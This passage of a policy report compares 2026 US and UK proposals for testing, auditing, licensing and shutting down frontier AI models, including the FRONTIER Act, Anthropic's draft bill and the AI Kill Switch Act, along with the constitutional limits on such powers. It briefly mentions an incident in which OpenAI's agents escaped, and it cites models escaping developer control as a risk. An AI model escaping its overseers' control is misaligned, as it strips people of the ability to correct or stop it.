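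According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act kept disclosure and audits but made the audits annual instead of six-monthly, and narrowed the override of state law to particular subjects. It also added an emergency power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new under secretary for AI security would license the auditors.

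Neither version requires a government test before release. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a developer could publish its transparency report "before or when deploying" the model, so officials might first read about a danger on launch day. They could still use the emergency power, but they would have to prove, mostly from the developer's own evidence, that a catastrophe was imminent.

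This design has the widest support because it requires the least of everyone. The sponsors don't have to decide which models are too dangerous to sell, developers keep control of their launch dates, and the government doesn't need hundreds of testers. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports supporters' argument that one national standard helps innovation more than a patchwork of state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the bill, as saying that incidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors".

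Critics objected most to the override of state law. The June draft would have blocked state rules on anything a developer does before deployment. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the stated purpose, which was to let the federal government set up "testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks". The draft could have blocked a state law requiring tests before release without requiring such tests itself.

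On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The revision also adds disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte, the Republican co-sponsor who made the original bill bipartisan, has not formally joined the revised bill. The changes might win over Democrats who want to protect state laws, but they might also lose Obernolte's support.

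### Anthropic's drafts

Anthropic has circulated its own draft among members of Congress. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and let registered outside evaluators review them. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

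If that description is accurate, Howard Lutnick could not have taken Fable 5 off the market with a letter under the draft, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He is probably right about the law, given how quickly the June letter worked. But the letter's legality was doubtful, and requiring a judge's order would give the developer the hearing that Anthropic lacked in June. The high threshold is harder to defend, because officials who found a serious weakness in a model's safeguards could rarely prove in advance that it would lead to a billion dollars of damage.

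Dario Amodei outlined a stricter proposal on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it includes mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, and independent tests backed by a government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. This delay would apply to use inside the company, which a review at release does not affect.

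### Shutdown powers and bans

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill would need far fewer testers than any review.

The wording of Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would leave large gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face that prompted the bill. The system must also have earned its operator $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, that exempts a model in its first months on sale, when nobody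 yet knows how people will misuse it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Casar thinks slowing development is not enough for systems too powerful to control. The ban would require someone to test models to decide which ones it covered. Such a broad definition would be hard to apply to a system that exceeds people at mathematics but not at running a business.

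### What the November elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. From January 2027 they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Bills that haven't passed by 3 January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then, and Obernolte had hoped for one on a combined package in December.

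Control of the committees matters first because it lets the new majority schedule hearings on testing bills that Republican leaders had left waiting and demand documents from officials and companies. A committee could, for example, subpoena the unpublished framework of August 2026 without the president's agreement or a new law.

Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would have to persuade at least four Republicans. President Trump, who remains in office until January 2029, could then veto the bill, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, that would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which is 11 more senators and 31 more representatives than the Democrats have.

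The president has favoured voluntary commitments so far, though his administration is putting more pressure on companies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. In July, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. If he proposes such a regulator, he might be more willing to sign a bill based on audits than a bill that gives the NSA a veto.

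The Associated Press found in early December that Democrats also had no clear consensus on which ideas should make it into a final law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel in the House because it would take work from their own committees. Democrats do have a reason to agree, since 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast.

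The MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act and revised FRONTIER Act all leave stronger state laws in place. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws in return for a duty of care on developers and a federal power to block unsafe models. Republican votes may depend on reviving part of that trade.

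### Why the president needs Congress

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't create a new duty for private companies unless the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. The limit is a practical reason for order 14409 to rely on voluntary access, separate from the political reasons for its clause disclaiming licensing.

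Administrations can look for authority in older laws, as President Biden did with the Defense Production Act for compulsory reporting, and as Lutnick did with export controls. The further they stretch such a law, the more likely they are to lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could make decisions of vast economic and political importance. A rule requiring approval before any frontier model is released would probably count as such a decision.

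Congress would also have to write the law carefully. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If the law leaves "covered model" or "unacceptably dangerous" vague, courts will decide what those words mean, perhaps years after the model under dispute has become obsolete.

### Is blocking a model a ban on speech?

Even a clear statute must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such a ban.

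Whether a model's release is speech depends partly on what the developer releases. Publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download looks most like publishing a document. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Parameters differ from source code, however, because a list of billions of them means almost nothing to a human reader.

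Selling access to a closed model looks more like providing a service, and it isn't settled whose speech the model's answers are. In an early ruling in a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Developers could argue instead that their decisions about how a model should answer express their own views, much as an editor's decisions do.

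A court could also accept that a model involves speech and still uphold a review. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court allowed a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The government can use the same argument to defend testing whether a model can break into networks, but it would have much more trouble defending a review of a model's answers about politics. The bills are therefore safer in court if they list specific dangers, as the American AI Security Act does, and keep reviewers from judging the opinions in a model's output.

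If a court treated a review as prior restraint, the procedure would matter a great deal. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that such a board must decide within a short, fixed period. To ban a film, the board must go to court itself and bear the burden of proof, and that court must rule promptly.

The American AI Security Act meets the first condition, because the developer can release the model once the government's deadline has passed. Anthropic's draft best meets the other conditions, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could halt a model. A licence with no deadline would be the easiest to challenge. The government would answer that an AI model, unlike a film, could help someone attack a power station, and that a judge can't assess classified evidence in a few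 days. The first point is strong, but the second is a reason to use a specialised court, not to go without one.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain has no bill to make review compulsory, but its ministers face fewer legal obstacles than their US counterparts. Courts can't strike down an act of Parliament, and the right to free expression in the Human Rights Act allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate for national security.

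In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After the party won, the government said in the King's Speech that July that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for those developers. The government then planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which the institute welcomed that November. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. They had not introduced it by early December 2026.

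This is the British proposal most likely to lead to compulsory testing, but the promise was only to place "requirements" on developers. Ministers could meet it by requiring developers to publish safety plans, as in the FRONTIER Act, or could go further and give AISI a right to obtain unreleased models. AISI would then no longer depend on developers' goodwill, though opponents fear that developers would be less candid with the institute and would launch later in Britain than elsewhere.

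Pressure for a law has grown in Parliament. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. A law that covers everything from facial recognition to frontier models would protect people from harms that AISI doesn't test for. But it would take longer to write than a short act on access to models, and disputes over its other parts could delay the testing rules. In November the business committee complained that Britain lacks statutory powers to obtain models. Ministers don't have to act on either committee's view.

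The other proposals before Parliament would do less to require tests before release:

- **The private member's bill on superintelligence** comes from an individual parliamentarian, and such bills rarely become law unless the government gives them time. A restriction on superintelligence would reach the models AISI tests now only if it defined the term broadly, as Sanders and Casar do.
- **The Lords amendments** on emergency shutdowns, which the Cabinet Office has argued against, would let ministers act if a system got out of control. These powers would apply only once a danger had appeared.
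- **The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill**, to which ministers plan to add AI provisions, would extend security and incident-reporting duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. A data centre's duty to protect its network doesn't oblige the developer of a model running there to let AISI test it.

The cyber bill has the best chance of becoming law because it is a government bill already before Parliament. Ministers could use it to require developers to report incidents like those of July 2026, which would help AISI decide what to test. To guarantee that AISI gets models before release, they would have to add a specific power to obtain them. That power would be hard to enforce against an American developer whose government had told it to refuse.
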